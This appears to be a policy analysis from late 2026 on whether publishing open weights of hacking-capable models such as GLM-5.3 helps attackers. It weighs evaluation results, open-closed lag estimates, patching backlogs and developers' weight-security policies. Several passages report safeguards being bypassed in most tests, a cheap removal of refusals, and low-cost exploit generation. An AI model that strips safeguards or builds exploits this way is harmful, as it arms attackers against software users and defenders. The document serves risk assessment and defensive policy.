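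Outside evaluators broadly confirmed Z.ai's account. On 17 September the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far. CAISI put it about four months behind the leading American systems, while Barry estimates a longer gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

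Irregular also tested whether the model could carry out a whole attack. It built 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, coordinate steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of the scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular tested Z.ai's official release of GLM-5.3, which refused none of the tasks.

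### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its own evaluation, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" for malicious users. Blanco (2026), in the Spanish-language article *GLM-5.3*, reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

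Those are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%. If we treat the attempts as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 percentage points, which is larger than the difference, so we can't tell from this test which model is better. Z.ai's much higher score of 54.4% on the same benchmark doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because Z.ai's figure includes credit for partial progress towards an exploit.

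In a second test, on 100 random tasks from an internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.2 in none. Anthropic also paired GLM-5.3 with a human expert for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a working attack. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

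Fasano and colleagues then tested the safeguards. Simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. None of these techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Blanco points out that the simulations didn't run any code. They measured whether the model would cooperate with an attacker, not how often the attacks would have succeeded.

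Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and a report that a free rival is dangerous could help it sell closed models. OpenAI has the same commercial interest, and its president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the announcement that such open models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". But the finding that GLM-5.3 is highly capable at hacking doesn't depend on either company, since CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute found much the same. The comparison of safeguards depends more on Anthropic, although the lack of refusals in Irregular's tests is consistent with it. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model can help defenders.

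Stronger refusals would have offered only limited protection, because people can remove them from open weights. CAISI had made the same point in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

### Why the Kimi K3 results were reassuring only briefly

A month before the GLM-5.3 announcement, the evidence on open models looked much less alarming. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American testing institutes, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same 41 ExploitBench tasks, all based on recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

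Kimi K3 did better at attacking the simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. This result doesn't carry over directly to real companies, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately built in a route for the attacker.

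GLM-5.3's results suggest that open models went from producing no complete exploits to producing several between two releases about a month apart. At the rate Anthropic measured, GLM-5.3 would produce about five complete exploits in 41 attempts. DeepLearning.AI's article cited Kimi K3's failure on ExploitBench as a sign that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat, which was a fair reading in August but is now out of date. The comparison between the two models is rough because the evaluations used different set-ups.

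Five is still far fewer than 20. GLM-5.3 had roughly matched the closed model that worried Anthropic in April, but by the summer the best closed models were much stronger. The release is therefore more worrying if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability than if it depends on how far attackers' models are ahead of defenders'.

### Which tiers could use it

Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 shows about 410,000 downloads in a month and lists 37 compressed versions. The model is about the same size as GLM-5.2, so it should cost about as much to run, and an amateur should be able to afford a few days' use.

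Anthropic's figures suggest that the other costs are also low. Its team spent about $4,400 on computing power to produce a copy of the model that rarely refused harmful requests. That is more than RAND's $1,000 budget for OC1 but less than half the budget for OC2. An amateur wouldn't have to pay it, because, according to Anthropic, several developers published their own modified versions within days of the release. In one case, Anthropic got a working exploit for a publicly known flaw for $20.40. At that price, the OC1 budget would cover 49 exploits.

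These cost figures come from people who knew what to ask for and could tell whether the result worked. Anthropic's browser trial used an expert, and Irregular's scenarios measured what the model could plan and carry out by itself. Neither measured how far a beginner would get against a real target. The case is therefore good evidence that OC1 attackers can now afford to use a capable hacking model, but it offers much less evidence about whether they still lack the skill to use one.

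Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, expects large changes among organised criminals. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he describes a criminal economy that includes brokers who sell access to victims' networks, markets for hacking tools, and campaigns with loose ties to states. He argues that no single task holds most of these groups back, but that AI agents they run privately could help with many tasks at once. Most of these groups would fall around OC2 and OC3 on RAND's scale. They have enough skill to direct the model and check its work, but not enough staff to do everything by hand.

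Saxe (2026) expects the most skilled attackers to gain less. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, he argues that a skilled team with enough resources can already break into any organisation it chooses, so defenders have more to gain from AI and more reason to adopt it quickly. He also notes that defenders outnumber attackers and have far more chips. He wants American developers to publish more open models, even though he called the previous GLM model an emergency. These positions are compatible if he is right that attackers will have such models anyway. His case for publishing would be weaker if a developer could keep a capability away from OC2 and OC3 attackers for long enough to matter.

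### How much harm followed

In *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, published on 6 October, Nathan Lambert, who had earlier called the alarm over Mythos misguided, accepted that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability people associated with Mythos. But he found little public evidence that anything had changed, even though the weights had been public for more than a month. According to Blanco's summary of the post, Lambert thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos, with more incidents but no sudden jump. He added that he still had a lot to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer would take years.

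The lack of traced attacks is weak evidence if investigators can rarely link an attack to a particular model. Suppose the release had led to ten serious attacks by early October, each with a 5% chance of being publicly traced to GLM-5.3 by then. The chance that none would be traced is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so Lambert could easily have found nothing. With 100 such attacks, the chance falls to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The 5% is a guess, but if it is right, the lack of traced attacks is good evidence that there weren't as many as 100, though only weak evidence that there weren't ten.

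The chance of tracing an attack may well be that low. Hugging Face learned which models had attacked it in July only because OpenAI identified them, and no developer could do that for an open model running on private machines. Five or six weeks is also a short time for someone to plan and carry out an attack, for the victim to notice it, and for investigators to publish their findings.

The silence Lambert observed counts most against the fear that publication would immediately turn large numbers of amateurs into serious attackers, because thousands of amateurs attacking at once would show up in the number of incidents even if nobody identified the model. It hardly counts against quiet use by OC4 and OC5, since a state agency would try to leave no sign of its spying.

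Lambert also argued that, according to public information, most known AI-assisted attacks used closed models. Saxe, by contrast, expects attackers to avoid relying on closed models because the developers monitor them and block abuse. Both could be right, because developers of closed models can see misuse on their own servers and publish reports about it, as Anthropic did with what Saxe calls the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. Nobody has a similar view of open models, so a count of documented cases will make closed models look worse by comparison than they are.

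An automated attack on Taiwan's government in August may have involved an open model. Researchers at the security company Dream found that the attacker had used open-source AI agents, Axios reported. An agent combines a model with software that lets it act. The software can be open while the model is closed, so the attacker may not have used open weights. Axios named no attacker, and the target isn't evidence of the attacker's tier, since hobbyists attack governments too. The report appeared in the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, before the weights were public, so the attack can't have resulted from their publication.

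By late October, Lambert was less sure of his position. On 25 October, in the podcast episode *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, he and his co-host Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong about open models. Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote about "Black October", a run of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities, including some in GitLab, which many programmers use to store and manage code. He called it the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had also just paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions of dollars, although Lambert cautioned that the industry had a long history of such thefts.

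These events weaken the reassurance of 6 October, but they don't show that publishing GLM-5.3 caused harm. A defender may have been the first to find a disclosed vulnerability, using an open model, a closed one or none. Lambert saw the strain on the people who respond to such emergencies as a sign that the system was working. To blame the release, investigators would need to show that attackers had used GLM-5.3 or a modified version of it, and that they couldn't have done the same damage with an older open model or a closed one.

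## How long does keeping weights closed keep a capability from each tier?

If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, another developer would probably have published a model as good before long. Keeping one model closed mostly delays when attackers in each tier get a capability, and rarely keeps it from them for good. We can compare that delay with the time defenders need.

### Four possible dates

While a model stays closed, an attacker can still get the same capability outside the developer's control by stealing the weights, training a similar model, distilling this one, or downloading an equally capable open-weight model. Tier k has the capability at the earliest of the four times:

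Tₖ = min(theftₖ, trainingₖ, distillationₖ, equal open release)

Tₖ is how many months closed weights keep the capability from tier k, counted from the day the developer could have published. Publishing reaches every tier on the same day and reduces Tₖ to zero for all of them, so Tₖ is also the delay against tier k that the developer gives up by publishing.

In an example with invented numbers, open models lag closed ones by six months, and a strong state can steal the weights in two months.

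| Attacker | Theft | Own training | Distillation | Equal open model | Delay lost by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur (OC1) | never | never | never | 6 | 6 months |
| Criminal syndicate (OC3) | 12 | never | never | 6 | 6 months |
| Mid-ranking state agency (OC4) | 9 | never | 4 | 6 | 4 months |
| Strong state (OC5) | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 2 months |

Publishing gives the amateur and the syndicate the capability six months sooner than keeping the weights closed would, but gives it to the strong state only two months sooner. If someone has already published an equal model with equally weak safeguards, the open-model column is zero in every row, and publishing doesn't give any attacker the capability sooner.

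An attacker gets the capability by whichever route opens first, so blocking one route helps only until the next one opens. Suppose the developer improves its security so that the strong state needs 12 months to steal the weights instead of 2. The state can still get the capability by distillation in month 5, so the extra security delays it by three months rather than ten. The security doesn't delay the amateur at all, because the amateur was waiting for an open model anyway.

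When the date of loss is uncertain, the expected delay is the probability-weighted average over the possible outcomes. If the state has an even chance of stealing the weights in month 2 and otherwise has to wait for distillation in month 5, the expected delay is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 months.

Theft dates are guesswork, since successful spies don't announce them. The date researchers can measure best is the arrival of an equal open model.

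### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure how far an open model lags by finding the earliest closed model that did about as well and counting the time between the two releases. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first such comparison for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

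The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The upper figure comes from longer simulated attacks. In the 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the longer simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

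AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, the later model, and about $85 with either Claude model. An amateur who waits for the open version can therefore make more attempts with the same money.

The American assessment, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), agrees closely on hacking. It also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. In overall ability, it matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. The assessment combines several tests using item response theory, a statistical method that uses which models solve which tasks to estimate the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together.

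The choice of test can change the answer by months. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data. CAISI's results fit this pattern. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private coding test that CAISI wrote.

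*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) has the newest comparison of general ability. It uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with scores that are comparable over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

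Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models at release, and 93 days behind by 3 December only because another 29 days had passed. The delay calculation should use the 64-day figure, which is how long that level of ability had been available only in closed models. The model still led the open models on the index on 3 December, so if Moonshot had kept the weights closed, amateurs would probably have waited at least 29 days longer for an open model of that level.

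Other estimates fall within the same range. Epoch AI finds that open models have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind in hacking.

Whether the lag will shrink or grow is less certain. In Mozilla's fit, the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects in April, expected the best open models to fall further behind in general ability. He thought they might keep pace better in narrow areas with plenty of public training data, such as coding.

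These figures may not match the delay a developer gets by keeping its own model closed. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became publicly available, and its developer may have had it for months by then. A developer behind the frontier also gets a shorter delay than the reported lag. If open models trail the best closed model by six months and a company's own model trails it by three, keeping that model closed delays amateurs by only about three months.

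### What Project Glasswing did with its head start

Lambert called a lag of 6 to 18 months "a good balance", because it leaves time to monitor new capabilities while open models continue to develop. He counts from when a capability exists inside a closed lab, so his range isn't directly comparable with lags counted from public release. Still, most of the recent measurements are near or below 6 months.

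Whether a few months are enough depends on what defenders can do in that time. The best test so far is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted defenders. Its members got access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a little under five months before amateurs could download GLM-5.3.

Anthropic and its partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that by October the company had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities found between April and July. That count comes from a survey of only some of the partners.

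Fixing them went much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Anthropic said this was because most reports were recent, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and the system for handling flaws was already overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the low number of patches "weird" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

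The figures from November look worse, but most of the findings they count were unchecked. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records, which would be a rate of 0.6%. Those findings are candidates produced by a model. Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, and outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of the candidates, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

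Anthropic had marked 5,087 findings as disclosed, so 217 fixes would be 4% of those. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count of 629 patches for the same number of reported flaws, or 12%. VulnCheck also suspects that a bug in Anthropic's ledger inflates the number marked as disclosed, which would make the true share higher. Maintainers have probably patched about a tenth of the open-source flaws reported to them.

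The partners may have done much better with their own software, because a company can fix its own code without waiting for volunteers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Companies usually disclose a flaw once they have a fix, so much of this increase probably comes from flaws they had already fixed.

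VulnCheck doubts that the flaws were very dangerous. It tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found evidence of exploitation for only two. If most of the flaws are of little use to attackers, the head start mattered less than the totals suggest. But the flaws in this sample are already public and many have fixes, and attackers may prefer flaws that nobody has reported.

### Months of delay against months of repair

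Defenders have to find a flaw, check it, report it, write a patch and get users to install it. Mythos Preview sped up the first step, and people then became the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that by October the company's scans of important software projects had produced more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which it had been able to review about 6,000 by hand.

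At the pace so far, five or six months is far too short to clear the backlog. If maintainers patched 629 flaws in the eight months from April to November, they averaged about 79 a month. At that rate, the other 4,458 reported flaws would take almost five years. The pace should improve, because Anthropic disclosed many of these flaws only recently and is shifting its support from finding flaws to fixing them and deploying patches.

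A delay can still help if defenders finish only part of the work. Suppose they repair 10% of the remaining serious flaws each month. In the earlier example, the strong state would face software with 19% of its serious flaws repaired after two months (1 − 0.9²), and amateurs would face software with 47% repaired after six months (1 − 0.9⁶). Defenders who start with the most dangerous flaws would reduce the danger by more than these percentages.

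Delay also gives amateurs less time to misuse a capability. If they get it six months later, they have six fewer months to misuse it, even if defenders do nothing. This matters most in biology, where building defences can take years and a lag of a few months covers only a small part of the work.

Keeping the weights closed doesn't guarantee that the flaws stay secret for the whole period. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally give software makers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, with more time for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the deadline is shorter because another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. VulnCheck reports that the number of findings Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September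 to 1,670 in early November.

A patch protects only the people who have installed it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Once a model like this is public, defenders have less time to deploy existing fixes. A head start therefore has to be long enough for defenders to write fixes and for users to install them. Installation is slowest in neglected systems, which are also the ones weak attackers can most easily break into.

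### When every developer expects another to publish

A developer can object that keeping its weights closed achieves nothing because a rival will soon publish an equally capable model. Lambert makes a similar argument about countries in Interconnects, writing that if the United States stopped building the best open models, another country would build them and become the centre of the technology.

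In the formula, a rival's coming release is a good reason to expect a short delay, but only if the developer weights it by an honest estimate of its probability. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a rival publishes next month, and that otherwise an equal open model takes six months. The expected delay is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5 months. A developer that assumes the rival will certainly publish would estimate one month, less than half the expected delay.

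The objection is also misleading when several developers use it at once. Suppose five developers could each publish an equally capable model, one in each of months 0 to 4, and a sixth will publish one in month 5 whatever the others do. The first developer says that its release gives amateurs the capability only one month earlier, because the second will follow. The other four say that their releases make no difference, because an equal model is already out. Each statement is true, and together they account for one month. But if all five held back, amateurs would wait until month 5, so the five releases together give them the capability five months earlier, and the developers' statements leave out four of those months.

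Small concessions can also shorten the lag over successive generations of models, just as small gains in dangerous skill add up when analysts compare each release only with the last. Suppose open models start six months behind the closed frontier and each new release cuts that lag by a month. Each developer can say that its own release made only a small difference, but after six releases no lag is left. An open release can also speed up the next one, since other developers can study it and build on it.

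This reply doesn't show that one developer should hold back alone. If the other four are going to publish regardless, the first developer's restraint adds only a month of delay. Gaining the other four months requires all five to hold back together, through an agreement or a rule that covers them all, and the sixth developer still limits the delay to five months. A rule in one country would leave out developers elsewhere, and three of the open models that set the recent lag measurements, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, are Chinese.

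## Must a developer that guards a model against theft also refuse to publish it?

A developer that keeps its weights closed to delay attackers also has to protect them from theft, or it loses the delay. The same reasoning seems to work in reverse. If a company tells the public that criminals must not get its model, publishing the model would contradict that, because criminals could get it too.

### The consistency claim

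We can state this as a claim about public safety with two halves:

- If safety requires keeping a model from thieves of some tier, it also forbids publishing the model.
- If a model is safe to publish, safety gives no reason to guard it.

The halves are logically equivalent. Let H be the expected harm when a given group holds the weights, and let L be the most harm that safety allows. The members of tier k are among the people who can download a published model, so:

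H(tier k) ≤ H(everyone)

If the harm from theft by tier k alone exceeds L, the harm from publication must exceed L too.

The argument applies whichever tier of attacker the developer fears, so a model that needs only SL2 fails the test just as one that needs SL4 does. Publication can pose a grave risk even when a model needs only a low security level. Google DeepMind, for example, judged that the people who would gain most from help with weapons are not skilled at stealing models.

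The inequality assumes that extra holders never reduce the harm, but some of them are defenders. Suppose a gang steals a hacking model that nobody else has and does 10 units of harm. If the developer publishes the model instead, attackers could do 16 units, but defenders use it to prevent 8, leaving 8. If the limit is 9, the developer would have to guard the model against the gang but could still publish it. This counterexample works only if defenders can't get the model any other way. Giving them private access while keeping the gang out would lead to less harm than either theft or publication.

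The claim also leaves out benefits. Publication helps the public and theft doesn't, so a developer could reasonably accept more risk from publication. It would then be arguing that the benefits justify the danger, not that the model is safe, and it should say so.

### Reasons to guard a model that may be safe to publish

Companies often guard weights because they are expensive to produce and customers pay for access to them, so even a harmless model can be worth stealing. Google DeepMind notes that considerations outside its safety framework may lead to stricter protection than the framework calls for, so outsiders can't infer from strong security that a model is dangerous. It is also consistent for a company to guard a harmless model this year and publish it next year, after customers have moved to a newer one.

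A company can also use this exception to hide a commercial motive behind a safety argument. If it cites safety, it should be able to name the dangerous capability and the attackers it fears. If it would guard a model without that capability just as closely, safety probably isn't the reason for its security.

A developer may also guard a model because it doesn't yet know what the model can do. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety policy. It had reached this view after a few days of tests. While still assessing the model, OpenAI strengthened the encryption and other protection of the weights, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. On 1 September, it concluded in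 *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

The precaution would have made sense even if Astra had turned out to be harmless. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous enough to cause 1,000 units of harm if published, and each month of delay deprives the public of 4 units of benefit. A month of testing that would catch the danger prevents an expected 50 units of harm, at the loss of 4 units of benefit.

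But this reason for guarding a model is temporary only if tests can eventually clear the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Anthropic warned in the same month that clearly ruling out its next capability threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". If they are right, a developer could keep assessing a model forever and never publish it. The developer can avoid this by stating beforehand what evidence would be enough to publish.

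Finally, a developer can guard a model until defenders have prepared for it, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. This fits the consistency claim if we apply the claim to each date separately. Safety requires both guarding and withholding the weights during the delay, but neither once defenders are ready.

Delaying publication only helps if the model stays secure in the meantime, because a thief who takes it in the first week can use it against unpatched systems. The danger also has to fall during the delay, and patches don't protect systems that lack them or software not yet written. A promise to publish once certain systems have fixes is therefore easier to defend on safety grounds than a promise to publish on a certain date.

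### What four developers' policies require

Four large American developers have policies that tie the security of weights to what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's framework reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) are both in their second versions.

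| Developer | Capability | Security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Its current "ASL-3" protections, or better |
| Anthropic | Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation to the industry |
| Anthropic | Automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams, including in AI | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation to the industry |
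| Google DeepMind | Adds severe expected harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation | SL2+ |
| Google DeepMind | Has substantially accelerated AI progress | SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | Can fully automate any of Google's AI research teams | SL4 |
| OpenAI | "High": for example, helps novices create known biological or chemical threats | A list of "High" controls, with no RAND level |
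| OpenAI | "Critical": for example, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided | Not yet specified in 2025; development halts until it is |
| Meta | "High" or "Critical": could contribute substantially to a catastrophe | Heightened access controls, with no RAND level |
| Meta | "Moderate or lower" | Depends on how Meta plans to release the model |

The four companies differ most in what they write about open weights. Anthropic doesn't mention publication. For models that could help with known weapons, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither its products nor theft of the weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer that published an unfiltered model would find it hard to make that argument honestly, because those people could get the model without using its products or stealing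 the weights.

In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained in the policy's change log that the weapons risk came from many users having unguarded models. It thought a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, was more likely to cause this than theft was. Publication would give many users an unguarded model directly, so Anthropic's reason for tolerating some risk of theft is also a strong reason not to publish.

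The SL4 entries are weaker than they look, because Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. For models that could help develop new weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. The policy also has no separate threshold for hacking, yet Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, so a company can refuse to publish a model for a reason its policy doesn't list.

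Google DeepMind comes closest to addressing the consistency claim. It says that releasing a model's weights, like modifying them without authorisation, could let attackers remove the model's safeguards. But it will accept less security than it recommends if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks", and it offers no method for comparing the two.

This clause alone doesn't allow Google to publish a dangerous model. Before any external release, the company must also judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk of harm to an acceptable level. Google can't monitor use, moderate accounts or patch jailbreaks on downloaded copies, so a published model would have to pass this test almost entirely because of what was built into it during training, or because it added little risk beyond that of models already available.

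OpenAI says that releasing a model's weights can require a new assessment, and that testers should fine-tune a model if its weights will be public. For a model that reaches High in biology or hacking, the company must show that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of misuse. It can argue that users can't extract the capability, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. If anyone can download the model, OpenAI can't rely on monitoring or trust, so it must show that users can't extract the capability even by retraining the model.

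The claim that a developer guarding a model against theft must also refuse to publish it applies most clearly to OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches this threshold when it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At this level, the policy's table of requirements lists only security controls, with no specific safeguards against misuse. OpenAI could therefore sell access to such a model widely but would have to protect its weights, and publishing them would defeat the only protection the policy requires.

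A developer can refuse to publish a model's weights and still let a very large number of people use it, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's broad release on 3 September, two days after OpenAI had designated it Critical. OpenAI kept the weights and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), restricted the strongest hacking functions. It also warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Some users will therefore get a worse service than the weights would give them.

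Meta applies the same standards to open releases, controlled API access and closed releases. A model that could substantially contribute to a catastrophe can be released only if safeguards reduce its risk to "moderate or lower", and at that level how Meta secures the weights depends on how it plans to release the model. In practice, then, Meta accepts both halves of the consistency claim, at least for catastrophic risks: that a dangerous model needs protection and can't be released as it is, and that a model safe enough to publish needs no protection on safety grounds.

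The result can still differ between an open and a closed release of the same model. If Meta relies on monitoring to bring the risk down to moderate, it can offer the model through an API but can't rely on the same safeguard for a download. Meta recognises this by requiring an updated safety report when a model moves from closed to open release. Oddly, Meta promises to prevent theft of Critical models only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", but attaches no such condition to the less dangerous High models.

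### Which attackers do developers name?

The consistency claim refers to thieves of some tier, so applying it requires knowing which attackers a developer is worried about. For *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang collected every description of attackers related to weapons of mass destruction and hacking from the safety policies of twelve developers, as they stood on 21 April 2026.

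Four of the twelve companies, Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI, described no attacker for either weapons or hacking. Anthropic described attackers for weapons but not for hacking. Other companies used terms that could cover almost anyone, such as G42's "determined actor" or the "well-resourced" attackers in several policies, but Amazon and Microsoft tied some of their terms to a level of education, such as an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking or a doctorate in a relevant science.

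Magic, a small AI company, gave the most precise description of an attacker in the survey: a malicious and talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing power. Even this attacker is hard to place on RAND's scale, because a student working alone resembles an OC1 or OC2 operation but this one has an OC3 budget. The description is useful for deciding how rigorously to test a model, but much less useful for deciding how well to secure it against theft.

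These descriptions can improve quickly. Four days before Zhang's cut-off date, Google DeepMind replaced the version he used, and Anthropic has revised its policy three times since that date. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic now gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities, which is specific enough for an evaluator to recruit a comparable team.

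Zhang's more worrying finding is that major open-weight developers outside his table, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have published little about the attackers they have in mind. Z.ai is a partial exception, since the framework it wrote with Concordia AI sorts users into tiers. These companies have told the public the least about how they decide which attackers to plan for, even though they have the most need to decide before release, because they can't change a model's safeguards afterward.

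A developer that says nothing about the matter may still have considered it privately, but outsiders can't check whether its decision to publish is consistent with its security decisions.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it

OpenAI faced both decisions at once in August 2025, as it prepared to publish gpt-oss-120b. Because an attacker can retrain downloaded weights, its researchers Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and other developers' open models.

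Even the specially trained versions performed worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both fields. Although the model could add a little biological risk, OpenAI concluded that it did not reach the level that would require High security and safeguards, and published it.

With this design, a single test could support a judgment about all five attacker tiers, because OpenAI had more expertise and computing power than nearly anyone who would download the model. If its own team couldn't train the model past the threshold, a hobbyist or a criminal group was unlikely to manage it with the methods of the time.

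It also satisfied the consistency claim, because OpenAI used the same threshold to decide whether the weights needed strong protection and whether it could release them. A year later, the same policy led OpenAI to tighten security for Astra and not publish it, which was consistent with publishing the earlier model.

The margin for error was smaller than a simple pass suggests. Zhang reports that the best open and closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI's policy also describes any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better techniques may draw out more later.

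These results all describe models from 2025. They are not evidence that the open models of late 2026 are safe, since some of those are far better at hacking. The procedure is still worth copying for other developers, provided they are willing to withhold the weights if the specially trained version crosses the threshold.

### What European and Californian law requires

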